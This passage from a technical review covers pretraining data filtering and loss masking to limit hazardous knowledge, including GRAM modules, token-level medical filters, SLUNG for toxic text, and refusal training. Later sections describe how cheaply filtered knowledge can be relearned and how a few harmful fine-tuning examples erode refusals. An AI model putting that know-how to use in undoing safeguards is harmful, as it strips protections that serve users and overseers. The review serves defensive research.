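The weak filter caused a 7% penalty even though it left every article on medicine, chemistry and environment in place, so the model must have been worse at those subjects because it had read less biology. Better labels would not eliminate this kind of loss, and Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to cause more of it.

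The model trained with masking was also slow to relearn biology. It took 350 steps of further training to reach the unfiltered model's loss, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model that had undergone unlearning after pretraining took only 50.

In principle, a developer could also keep a copy with the reserved parameters intact for trusted users such as medical researchers. With the settings above, that copy would be of little use to them, because its penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion. Looser masking and more reserved units reduced that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was then 88%, lower than with either filter.

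### Separate modules for separate domains

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for producing both kinds of copy. Their method, GRAM (short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small networks, or modules, to each layer of a model, one for each forget domain. With four domains, the output of the modified part of a layer is:

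$$h_{\text{out}} = E_0(h) + m_1E_1(h) + m_2E_2(h) + m_3E_3(h) + m_4E_4(h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $E_0$ is the core network, which is always on, and $E_1$ to $E_4$ are the modules. Each $m$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer can set these values separately for each user, so one training run gives 16 combinations of modules.

The four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain supplied 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always updates the module but updates the core only half the time. On general text, training always updates the core, and in a fifth of cases a random module is also switched on, so the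 core learns to work with or without one.

With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. The researchers then discarded half the labels. In GRAM, unlabelled text updated the core and every module, whereas the filter kept it as general text. They compared the two by compute ratio, the fraction of an unfiltered model's training compute that would give the same loss. With every module off, GRAM's ratio on the forget domains was 0.60, against 0.85 for the filter. On general text it was 0.96, against 0.99.

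This is evidence for absorption on more realistic text than Spanish stories, but the missing labels may have made the test too easy. Half of all the text lost its labels, regardless of how hard it was to classify. A real classifier tends to miss documents that don't resemble its training examples, and a module may be less likely to absorb those. The Wikipedia experiment is better in this respect because its labelling errors came from a real classifier.

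A ratio of 0.60 also doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its knowledge of virology, because most of a virology paper is ordinary language that the model can learn elsewhere. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of specialised tokens. As they trained larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, the ratio on the forget domains fell for both GRAM and filtering. They think this is because small models mostly learn general language from a specialist text, while larger ones learn more of what is specific to the subject.

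It is harder to judge how much filtering harms neighbouring knowledge. The score for general text combines web pages, code and research papers from many fields, so losing only harmless microbiology would barely change it. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a hazardous ability cleanly from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

### Removing whole proteins

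Filtering documents is simpler when the data isn't ordinary language. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and predicts missing amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed whole sequences that a public database listed as viral. Their widest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones.

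Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Training on viral sequences evidently did little to help the models predict other proteins, whereas the Wikipedia models relied on biology text to do well on medicine. A single family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the decline in the largest filtered model's ability to predict viral sequences.

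Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100 if suitable text were available. *Deep Ignorance* had argued that the text would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

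## Filtering single tokens out of pretraining data

A protein database labels each sequence as viral or not, so a developer can remove whole viral sequences and lose little else. Web pages are harder to sort because many of them mix subjects. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English pages that also contained French.

Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of a pretraining corpus token by token and compared the results with those of a filter that removes whole documents. They used FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value, because in early trials with ordinary web text even their largest models did poorly on medical tests, which left too little medical ability for a filter to remove.

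### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

To train a token classifier, the researchers needed texts with the medical tokens already labeled. They got the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying what goes on inside language models.

When a language model reads a token, it produces an internal state, a long list of numbers that reflects both the token and the text before it. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

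$$x \approx b + a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_md_m$$

Here $x$ is the internal state and $b$ is a constant. Each $d$ is one feature's fixed pattern of numbers, and each $a$ is that feature's activation, meaning how strongly the feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing $x$ accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the activations are zero for any given token, and the few others roughly describe it.

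Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. The researchers also scored how well each description fitted its feature and discarded features whose descriptions scored below 0.9. This left 600 medical features, just under 4% of the total.

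The researchers' rule marks a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average activation. For a feature with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off would be 2.1. The rule requires two features because some are very broad. They range from a feature for any reference to health to one for research on a single drug, and a biochemistry term that the researchers didn't count as medical could easily activate the broad one. The feature descriptions also varied in quality, so any single feature might have the wrong label.

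The rule then marks any token that is next to a marked one and activates at least one medical feature, even weakly. It repeats this step until there are no more tokens to mark. Suppose that only "catheter" in "insert the catheter" passes the strict test. If "the" weakly activates a medical feature, the rule marks it in the first round, then marks "insert" in the second if that word also activates one. A function word can activate a medical feature because the model's internal state at that word also reflects the text before it.

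This also suggests that the rule can miss medical words that appear before their context. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "insert" can't reflect the later word "catheter". The rule will mark "insert" only if earlier text already suggests medicine. If a text begins with "Insert the catheter", the rule could easily miss the first word.

The researchers chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that the labels contain systematic errors. They wanted a classifier that would learn the general pattern and ignore some of these errors, so they didn't expect an ideal one to match the labels perfectly.

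### A small classifier that reads in both directions

Running Gemma and its autoencoder over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers trained a classifier that needs less. They labelled 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers, and sampled 8.2 million tokens from these to train it. Half of the sampled tokens were medical.

The classifier consists of two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and a formula. For each token, the formula takes the internal states of both models, multiplies each number in them by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, the classifier flags the token. Only the formula's weights are trained on the medical labels. Rathi and Radford preferred this to retraining the whole classifier because it makes the classifier less likely to learn accidental patterns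 in noisy labels.

The more common way to build a model that uses context on both sides is to hide random words in a text and train the model to fill them in. ModernBERT and RoBERTa are models of this kind. The pair of one-way models did better, even against a model about three times as large:

| Model under the formula | Parameters | F1 on papers and web pages | F1 on web pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
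| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-style model trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| One-way pair trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Same pair, with half its training text from medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

To see whether these scores mattered, the researchers filtered the corpus with each classifier, removing exactly 20% of the tokens each time, and trained models on the rest. Classifiers with higher scores generally made better filters. Anthropic's prompted Sonnet classifier did not make a better filter despite its high score, but that score came from generated answers, whereas the last column here comes from the same kind of web page that the filter would have to handle.

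The scores still measure agreement with the autoencoder rule, not with people, and the final F1 probably overstates precision on the real corpus. Rathi and Radford put the classifier's error rate at 11%. If that figure and the F1 of 0.894 come from the same test, about half of the test tokens must have been medical, whereas the share in the corpus is much lower. If one corpus token in ten were medical and the classifier were wrong about 11% of medical and non-medical tokens alike, then out of 1,000 tokens it would correctly flag 89 of the 100 medical ones and wrongly flag 99 of the other 900, for a precision of 0.47. The real precision is probably higher, because the classifier flagged nothing in about 23% of documents, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 11% of non-medical tokens.

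Filtering with this classifier takes a modest amount of compute compared with training, although *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost among the obstacles to filtering large datasets. Running a model over a text takes roughly a third of the compute needed to train it on that text. By that rule of thumb, labelling the corpus with the final pair would take about 8% of the compute needed to train the researchers' largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and about 0.15% of the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text.

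### Comparing token and document filters

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They tried both loss masking, which leaves the medical words in the model's input, and token removal, which hides them.

Any filter can remove more medical text by being stricter, so a fair comparison also has to measure how much other knowledge the model loses. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both classifiers so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus and measured its loss on medical and biology papers. When the two kinds of filter raised medical loss by the same amount, the token filter raised biology loss by less. One would expect this if half the text in a typical flagged document isn't medical.

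They then measured how the effect changed with model size. As in the Wikipedia experiment on gradient masking, they converted the loss into compute:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. These are penalties of about 99.99% and 97% in the terms used for the Wikipedia experiment. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

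The slowdown figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the models that define it, which makes it less reliable. If the amount of text grows in proportion to a model's size, training compute grows with the square of the size, so the largest model used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model well below 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the main series.

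The test text also favours token filtering. After collecting medical papers for the test, the researchers used the autoencoder rule to strip out the non-medical tokens. The medical loss therefore covers only tokens that the rule labels as medical, which are the ones the filter was trained to remove. Medical content that the rule misses would stay in the training data, and the test wouldn't measure it. Loss also favours masking because a model that was not trained to predict a specialised word will give it a very low probability, which raises the loss sharply whether or not the model understands the subject. Rathi and Radford recognised this advantage, so they also tested their largest models with questions.

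### Medical exams and everyday questions

For the exams, the researchers gave the models extra training on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions so that a low score would reflect missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general science and non-science subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

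Document filtering also brought scores on both medical exams close to chance. The token-filtered models scored lower on the US licensing questions and on a broader set of medical questions, but scores near chance on a multiple-choice test have little room to fall further. The exams therefore separate the two methods much less clearly than the compute figures do.

The difference was larger on open questions. The researchers asked the models common health questions from a search dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Compared with no filtering, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer and relevant or coherent answers three to four times rarer. Document filtering had a milder effect. On ordinary non-medical requests, filtering made the answers very slightly worse, though this comparison used a single training run.

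The filtered models' wrong answers show what they had lost. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, they all discussed temperature, and the one trained with token removal explained that a cold involves a lack of heat. They knew the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one. The model trained with masking answered a question about diabetic eye disease with general advice on diet and exercise. Such advice could have stayed in the training text because the researchers' definition of medicine excluded wellness.

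How much biology a model loses depends on how strict the filter is. Glarou and Jaggi repeated token removal on a model with about a billion parameters and hid 20% of the tokens, more than twice the share that would have maximised their classifier's F1. Loss on correct answers rose by 3.04 for medical questions, 1.01 for biology questions and 0.12 for general ones. The increases for medicine and biology were more than twice those from their document filter. A developer who wants to remove more medicine with a token filter should therefore expect to lose more biology too. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, which matched filters by their effect on medicine.

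### Relearning the missing medicine

Someone with a copy of a filtered model can restore its missing medical knowledge by training it on medical text. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens this took for the model's medical loss to match an unfiltered model's. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method applied to a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than any of the others, but most of that difference disappeared within a few training steps.

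Token removal thus remained effective more than four times as long as masking. This fits the concern that a model can learn something about masked words from seeing them in context. The gaps that removal left in the training text did no obvious harm to the model's general abilities, although they could have confused it, and the model could still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions.

Glarou and Jaggi found that adding active suppression of medicine during pretraining to document filtering made relearning much slower than filtering alone. With suppression, their largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss, compared with 0.23 million after token removal and 0.10 million after document filtering. Even so, 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

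Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through pretraining, the slowdown on medicine was roughly a tenth as large as with masking throughout. A developer who filters only the last stage of training to save money would lose most of the benefit.

### How much wrong labels matter

Any real filter for dangerous knowledge will make mistakes, perhaps more than a filter for medicine does. To find out how much this matters, the researchers deliberately made their best classifier worse by flipping some of its decisions at random. If a share $a$ of the original decisions is correct and each has a probability $r$ of being flipped, the new error rate is:

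$$e = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

The first term counts correct decisions that a flip makes wrong, and the second counts wrong decisions that stay wrong. With $a = 0.89$, flipping one decision in ten gives $0.089 + 0.099 = 0.188$, so the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. If errors are equally common among medical and other tokens, about 70% more medical text gets through the filter.

Raising the best classifier's error rate even slightly made filtering much less effective, while further errors made less and less difference. A filter's mistakes can't cancel out the way random mistakes in a classifier's training labels can, because the model trains on every token that gets through. Similarly, filtering lost much of its effect when Roland and colleagues discarded half of their labels.

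Random flips are a convenient test but not a very realistic one. They spread the missed tokens evenly, so the model trains on fragments of every medical topic but never on a complete one. A real classifier may do well on most topics but miss nearly everything about one, such as a new field with unfamiliar vocabulary. For a dangerous subject, one intact topic could matter more than the same number of scattered tokens.

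A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more tokens. On the earlier page with 20 medical tokens and 180 others, a very cautious filter that flags half of the page might catch all 20 medical tokens along with 80 of the others. The medical content is gone, but 100 of the 180 harmless tokens remain. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. They tested this with masking, on models with up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, the stricter filters came closer to the goal of poor medical performance with good performance elsewhere.

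However, the stricter filters also reduced the models' general ability, so the developer has to use more compute to recover it. Masked words remain visible as context, but removing them with a filter this strict would leave a text with half its words missing. Developers who are already short of good training text may find even masking hard to accept.

### Training a token classifier on rough labels

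The autoencoder method depends on having features for the subject being filtered. Gemma had hundreds of suitable features for medicine, which is a large subject, but a small model may not have enough for a narrow or advanced technical field. The researchers therefore tried labels that are much easier to get. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document containing it.

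These labels are wrong for many tokens, since they mark every "the" in a medical article as medical. But the classifiers trained on them did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, both in agreement with the autoencoder rule and as filters. This is probably because "the" is just as common in articles labelled as harmless, so the classifier receives contradictory labels for it and learns to give it little weight, while "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical articles. However, the filters trained on rough labels improved less as the models grew, so the gap might widen.

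This is encouraging for subjects where nobody can say which words are dangerous but an expert could sort the documents. It also offers an alternative to FineHarm's fixed rule that the nouns, verbs and adjectives of a harmful sentence are the harmful part. With enough varied text, a classifier might learn which words are harmful from how often they appear in harmless sentences.

In a related experiment, the researchers built weak classifiers on a pair of language models with 13 million parameters each, then used them to label new text for training classifiers built on the 224-million-parameter pair. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the weak one that had labeled its training data, but the larger document classifier was consistently worse than its weak counterpart. This may be because a document provides only one label while a page of tokens provides hundreds, giving a token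 classifier far more chances to average out labeling mistakes.

### Dual-use text and larger models

All of these classifiers detect medical knowledge, so they can miss text that improves medical ability in other ways. A passage on weighing evidence for competing explanations might help a model with diagnosis even if it contains no medical words. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by measured influence instead, which would require methods that trace an ability to individual tokens.

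The researchers used medicine as the stand-in and treated the whole subject as unwanted, so they also avoided the difficult decision of whether a particular medical fact was good or bad. With dual-use text, the same sentence may help both someone developing a treatment and someone who wants to cause harm. A more precise classifier can't settle which of them the model should serve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity.

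Anthropic, where Rathi did this work, calls filtering a blunt instrument for a related reason, that it produces one model with the same fixed abilities for everybody. Rathi and Radford use the same phrase, but they still consider filtering the safer choice for dual-use knowledge while later safeguards remain easy to get around. They propose offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Since most of the effect of filtering comes from the early part of training, they think a developer could make the complete version fairly cheaply by adding the missing text afterwards. They expect the same step to be expensive for an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's tests make that less certain, because small amounts of text undid the filtering, although matching a loss on medical papers is much easier than acquiring a dangerous skill.

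It isn't known how token filtering behaves in models much larger than 1.8 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from Roland and colleagues, who found that the effect of filtering kept growing up to 5 billion parameters. But they filtered whole labelled datasets rather than single tokens, and they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool while answering a question. *Deep Ignorance* had found that filtered models could use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject in writing gives a monitoring system more to examine. They recommend combining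 filtering with other safeguards.

Labelling also gets harder as the model being trained gets larger. In these experiments, models far more capable than the ones in training chose the medical features and labelled the documents. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to do this. Weak classifiers did help train a better one, which suggests a way around this, but the classifiers were small models separating medical words from ordinary ones.

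## Letting a model read harmful text without learning to write it

A model may still have to deal with a subject that its developers filtered out of its training data. Users will ask about it, and a developer may want to use the model as a guardrail that judges whether other text is safe. A model trained without examples of insults or threats may be bad at recognising them. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Most of the evidence comes from work on toxic language, where they first noticed it.

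### Early evidence from toxicity filters

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. They gave the model toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% without filtering to 41% with it.

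The model also became worse at handling toxic text. Its loss rose by 0.9 on the documents most likely to be toxic, but by only 0.17 on those least likely. The F1 score of a classifier that detected toxicity from the model's internal states fell modestly, from 0.78 to 0.73, and some of that drop may have come from training on a much smaller corpus.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. A model trained with an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, was the best at identifying it. An inverse filter also shrinks the corpus, so the amount of text can't explain that model's advantage.

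The differences were small, though. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed all general web pages from another corpus. These pages made up more than a quarter of the text and were among its more toxic parts, but removing them lowered identification scores by only about 2% on average. Fine-tuning on labelled examples evidently compensated for most of what the model had missed. Longpre and colleagues still advised developers to prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining and to curb toxic output later.

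In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The model trained with 10% 4chan data initially scored 50 out of 100 on one toxicity test, compared with 41 for the model trained only on clean text. But its toxicity was easier to suppress by steering, which shifts the model's internal states away from toxicity as it writes. Weak steering lowered its score to 16. The model trained only on clean text still scored 20 under strong steering, which also did more damage to its general language ability.

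Li and colleagues suggest that a concept that is rare in the training data overlaps with unrelated ones in the model's internal states, so pushing the model away from it disturbs other abilities. More examples make the concept more distinct. The extra toxic text helped a lot when they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but hardly at all with ordinary fine-tuning. Above 10%, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again.

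### Changing the loss on harmful tokens

A model trained this way first learns to write toxic text, and a later safeguard has to stop it from doing so. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that could recognise such text without learning to produce it. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps harmful tokens in the training text, where the model can read them, but changes the loss on them. The model learns to predict the harmless tokens as usual.

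SLUNG has two versions. The first is loss masking, so only the harmless tokens count. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for the token at position $i$, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i\ \text{harmless}} -\log p_i$$

The second adds a penalty, called an unlikelihood loss, for expecting the harmful tokens:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \sum_{i\ \text{harmless}} -\log p_i \;+ \sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} -\log(1-p_i)$$

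The penalty is about 0.01 when the model gives a harmful token a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. It is gentler than the reversed loss used in unlearning because it has almost no effect once the token's probability is low, while the reversed loss keeps pushing the probability down however low it already is.

Either way, the harmful tokens still influence training through the tokens that follow them. Suppose one forum user insults another and the next sentence is "Please keep this civil." Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the insult. But the model will predict the reply better if its internal states at the insult record that somebody has been rude, because later positions draw on those states, so training pushes the states to record it. This pressure to understand the insult is only as strong as the connection between the two sentences. If the second one changes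 the subject, or if the whole document is abuse, training teaches the model little about the insult.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that models learn from tokens as context. Yuan and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong words that were plausible according to a small language model, which raised the trained model's loss on clean text. Masking the loss on those words undid none of this increase. Keeping the loss but marking the same words as unreliable in the model's input undid about 40% of it. The words were wrong rather than harmful, but the result supports the idea behind SLUNG and also means that masking the loss on a token doesn't cancel the token's influence.

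*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained on text containing an invented marker token. The loss on the marker was masked so that a model would respond to it but not learn to write it. A comparison model learned to write the marker as well. The two behaved equally well at first, but after fine-tuning on risky advice, the one trained with masking was markedly safer. The researchers don't know why masking made such a difference.

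### Training on toxic Reddit threads

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered its training data for toxicity. They trained a copy saved shortly before the end of pretraining on the last 4 billion tokens. In most versions, they replaced some of the original text with about 212 million tokens (5% of the total) from Reddit documents that had failed OLMo's toxicity filter.

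An automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and every token took the score of its sentence. Even in these documents, 97 million tokens were in sentences that the classifier considered almost certainly harmless. Another 34 million were in definitely toxic sentences, and 81 million were in between. The researchers compared five models:

| Model | Harmless Reddit sentences | Possibly toxic sentences | Definitely toxic sentences |
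|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless sentences only | Learned | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary training | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| SLUNG with masking | Learned | Visible, loss masked | Visible, loss masked |
| SLUNG with penalty | Learned | Learned | Visible, penalised |

Each model continued 2,000 prompts, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. Recognition was measured with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, fitted to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled comments and tested on 2,000 others. Its score reflects how often it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one.

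The original model wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved recognition and made the output much more toxic. Both versions of SLUNG led to better recognition than ordinary training did, and to far less toxic output. They kept this advantage after the researchers fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions.

The model trained only on the harmless sentences learned to predict the same Reddit sentences as the masked model but never saw the toxic ones around them. It was no better than the original model at recognising toxicity, so the masked model's improvement must have come from reading the toxic sentences. In another test, with a single run per setting, recognition kept improving as the researchers added more toxic text, up to 320 million tokens in a billion. The masked model's output also became more toxic,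 though much more slowly than with ordinary training.

These results come from adding toxic text at the very end of pretraining, and Wang and colleagues leave training from scratch for later work. They also leave open whether SLUNG makes a model harder to trick into writing harmful text. Perspective's toxicity ratings are imperfect too. After Welbl and colleagues had strongly reduced a model's toxicity, people considered most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as toxic to be harmless.

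### Why false labels matter more with the penalty

If a classifier wrongly labels a harmless sentence as toxic, masking only removes one chance for the model to learn from it, while the penalty trains the model to avoid every word in the sentence, including structural tokens. Even when the label is correct, the penalty has some of this effect on the sentence's harmless words.

Wang and colleagues penalised only the definitely toxic sentences because they found that penalising the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse. The penalised model still did worse than the masked model on unseen harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 17 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The gap corresponds to an extra loss of about 0.04 per token,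 although the penalty covered fewer than a third as many tokens as the mask.

The two versions were almost identical on text from OLMo's usual training corpus, so the collateral loss occurred on harmless writing that resembled the harmful text. A developer unsure of its labels would therefore do better to use masking. Masking also made better use of large amounts of toxic text.

### Learning facts about people the model doesn't name

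In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about the fictional authors mentioned earlier, treating only the authors' names as harmful. They then asked the model the questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were fully correct or at least contained some correct information.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct or better |
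|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| SLUNG with masking | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| SLUNG with penalty | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often gave names because it copied them from the questions. With masking, the model almost stopped doing this, although the loss did not penalize it. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the reward for a word can be enough to keep it out of a model's answers. However, the share of fully correct answers was about a quarter lower with masking than with ordinary training. The names were also unusually easy to label, because a name is a fixed string that a program can find without error.

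The model learned facts about the authors because the masking covered their names but left the biographical facts as training material. Rathi and Radford masked the medical content itself, which left little text that required medical knowledge to predict, and their model learned little medicine. What a model learns from text with masked tokens therefore depends heavily on what it must know to predict the remaining tokens.

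### Teaching filtered models to refuse

The findings on toxicity suggest that a model without medical knowledge should have trouble learning to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this on their largest models, which had already been trained for chat. They fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer other requests normally. They repeated the training three times for each model and tested the results on new questions of both kinds.

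The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests poorly, and refused ordinary requests almost as often.

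Only token removal made refusal easier to learn. Masking, which is closer to SLUNG, did not. The doubling also implies that the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even right after being trained to refuse them. It might have caught up with more training, in which case the experiment shows how easily the models learn to refuse, not how well they could eventually do it.

The document-filtered model's problem seems to depend on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. Token removal still gave the best results, and masking matched the unfiltered model.

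Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the work on toxicity. A model trained without toxic text has still seen most of the words that toxic text uses, so it has to judge how they are being used. But a model trained without medical tokens has rarely or never seen words like "catheter", so it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why masking didn't help, since a model trained with masking has read the medical words many times.

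They also tested recognition directly, by fitting linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probes for telling neurology from infectious disease did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones. This is consistent with token-filtered models representing all medical text as similarly unfamiliar.

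A developer who wants the model to refuse every medical question may not mind this. But it would seriously limit a model that should discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another, or a guardrail that has to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject. Such a model probably needs to have read about the subject, as the work on toxicity suggests.

The evidence for the explanation is also incomplete. Rathi and Radford compared branches of medicine only on models with 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the models in the refusal test. Larger models might do better, as they did at recognising medicine in general. The researchers also didn't test whether the models refuse because the words are unfamiliar. If they do, they might refuse harmless questions about an obscure hobby, which a test with everyday requests would be unlikely to reveal. They might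 also answer a medical question that uses only everyday words, such as whether it is safe to take two of the white tablets at once.

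## Scoring the tokens of fine-tuning data for safety

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can stop refusing them after further training. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads prompts with the responses they want, and the provider trains its model on them and gives the customer access to the result. The provider wants the new model to refuse whatever the old one refused, but customers choose the examples and may include harmful ones by mistake or on purpose.

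### Why a little fine-tuning undoes refusals

Safety training seems to change mainly how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training. On the same harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. Making the Llama without safety training start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" was nearly enough by itself to prevent harmful answers, whose share fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

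Qi and colleagues think the training data is partly responsible, because people don't naturally write responses that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same pattern. A model tends to continue a response the way it began, so safety training gets very little signal at later positions.

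Refusals that depend on a few tokens are easy to undo. A safety-trained model assigns a low probability to a helpful opening in response to a harmful request. When a training example contains such an opening, the loss on those tokens is high, so training changes their predictions most. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, though less severely. Training on conversation summaries raised the share to 23.4% in Llama 2 but hardly changed it in Gemma. The damage may be superficial, since Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that a few safety examples could restore the refusals.

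If the first few tokens matter most, a provider can protect those. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that in effect multiplies the training signal from each token by a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{2}{1 + (p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{orig}})^{\beta_i}}$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the token's probabilities under the original model and the model in training. They are equal at the start, so every weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely, its weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_i$ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_i$ to 0.5 for the first token of the response, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth.

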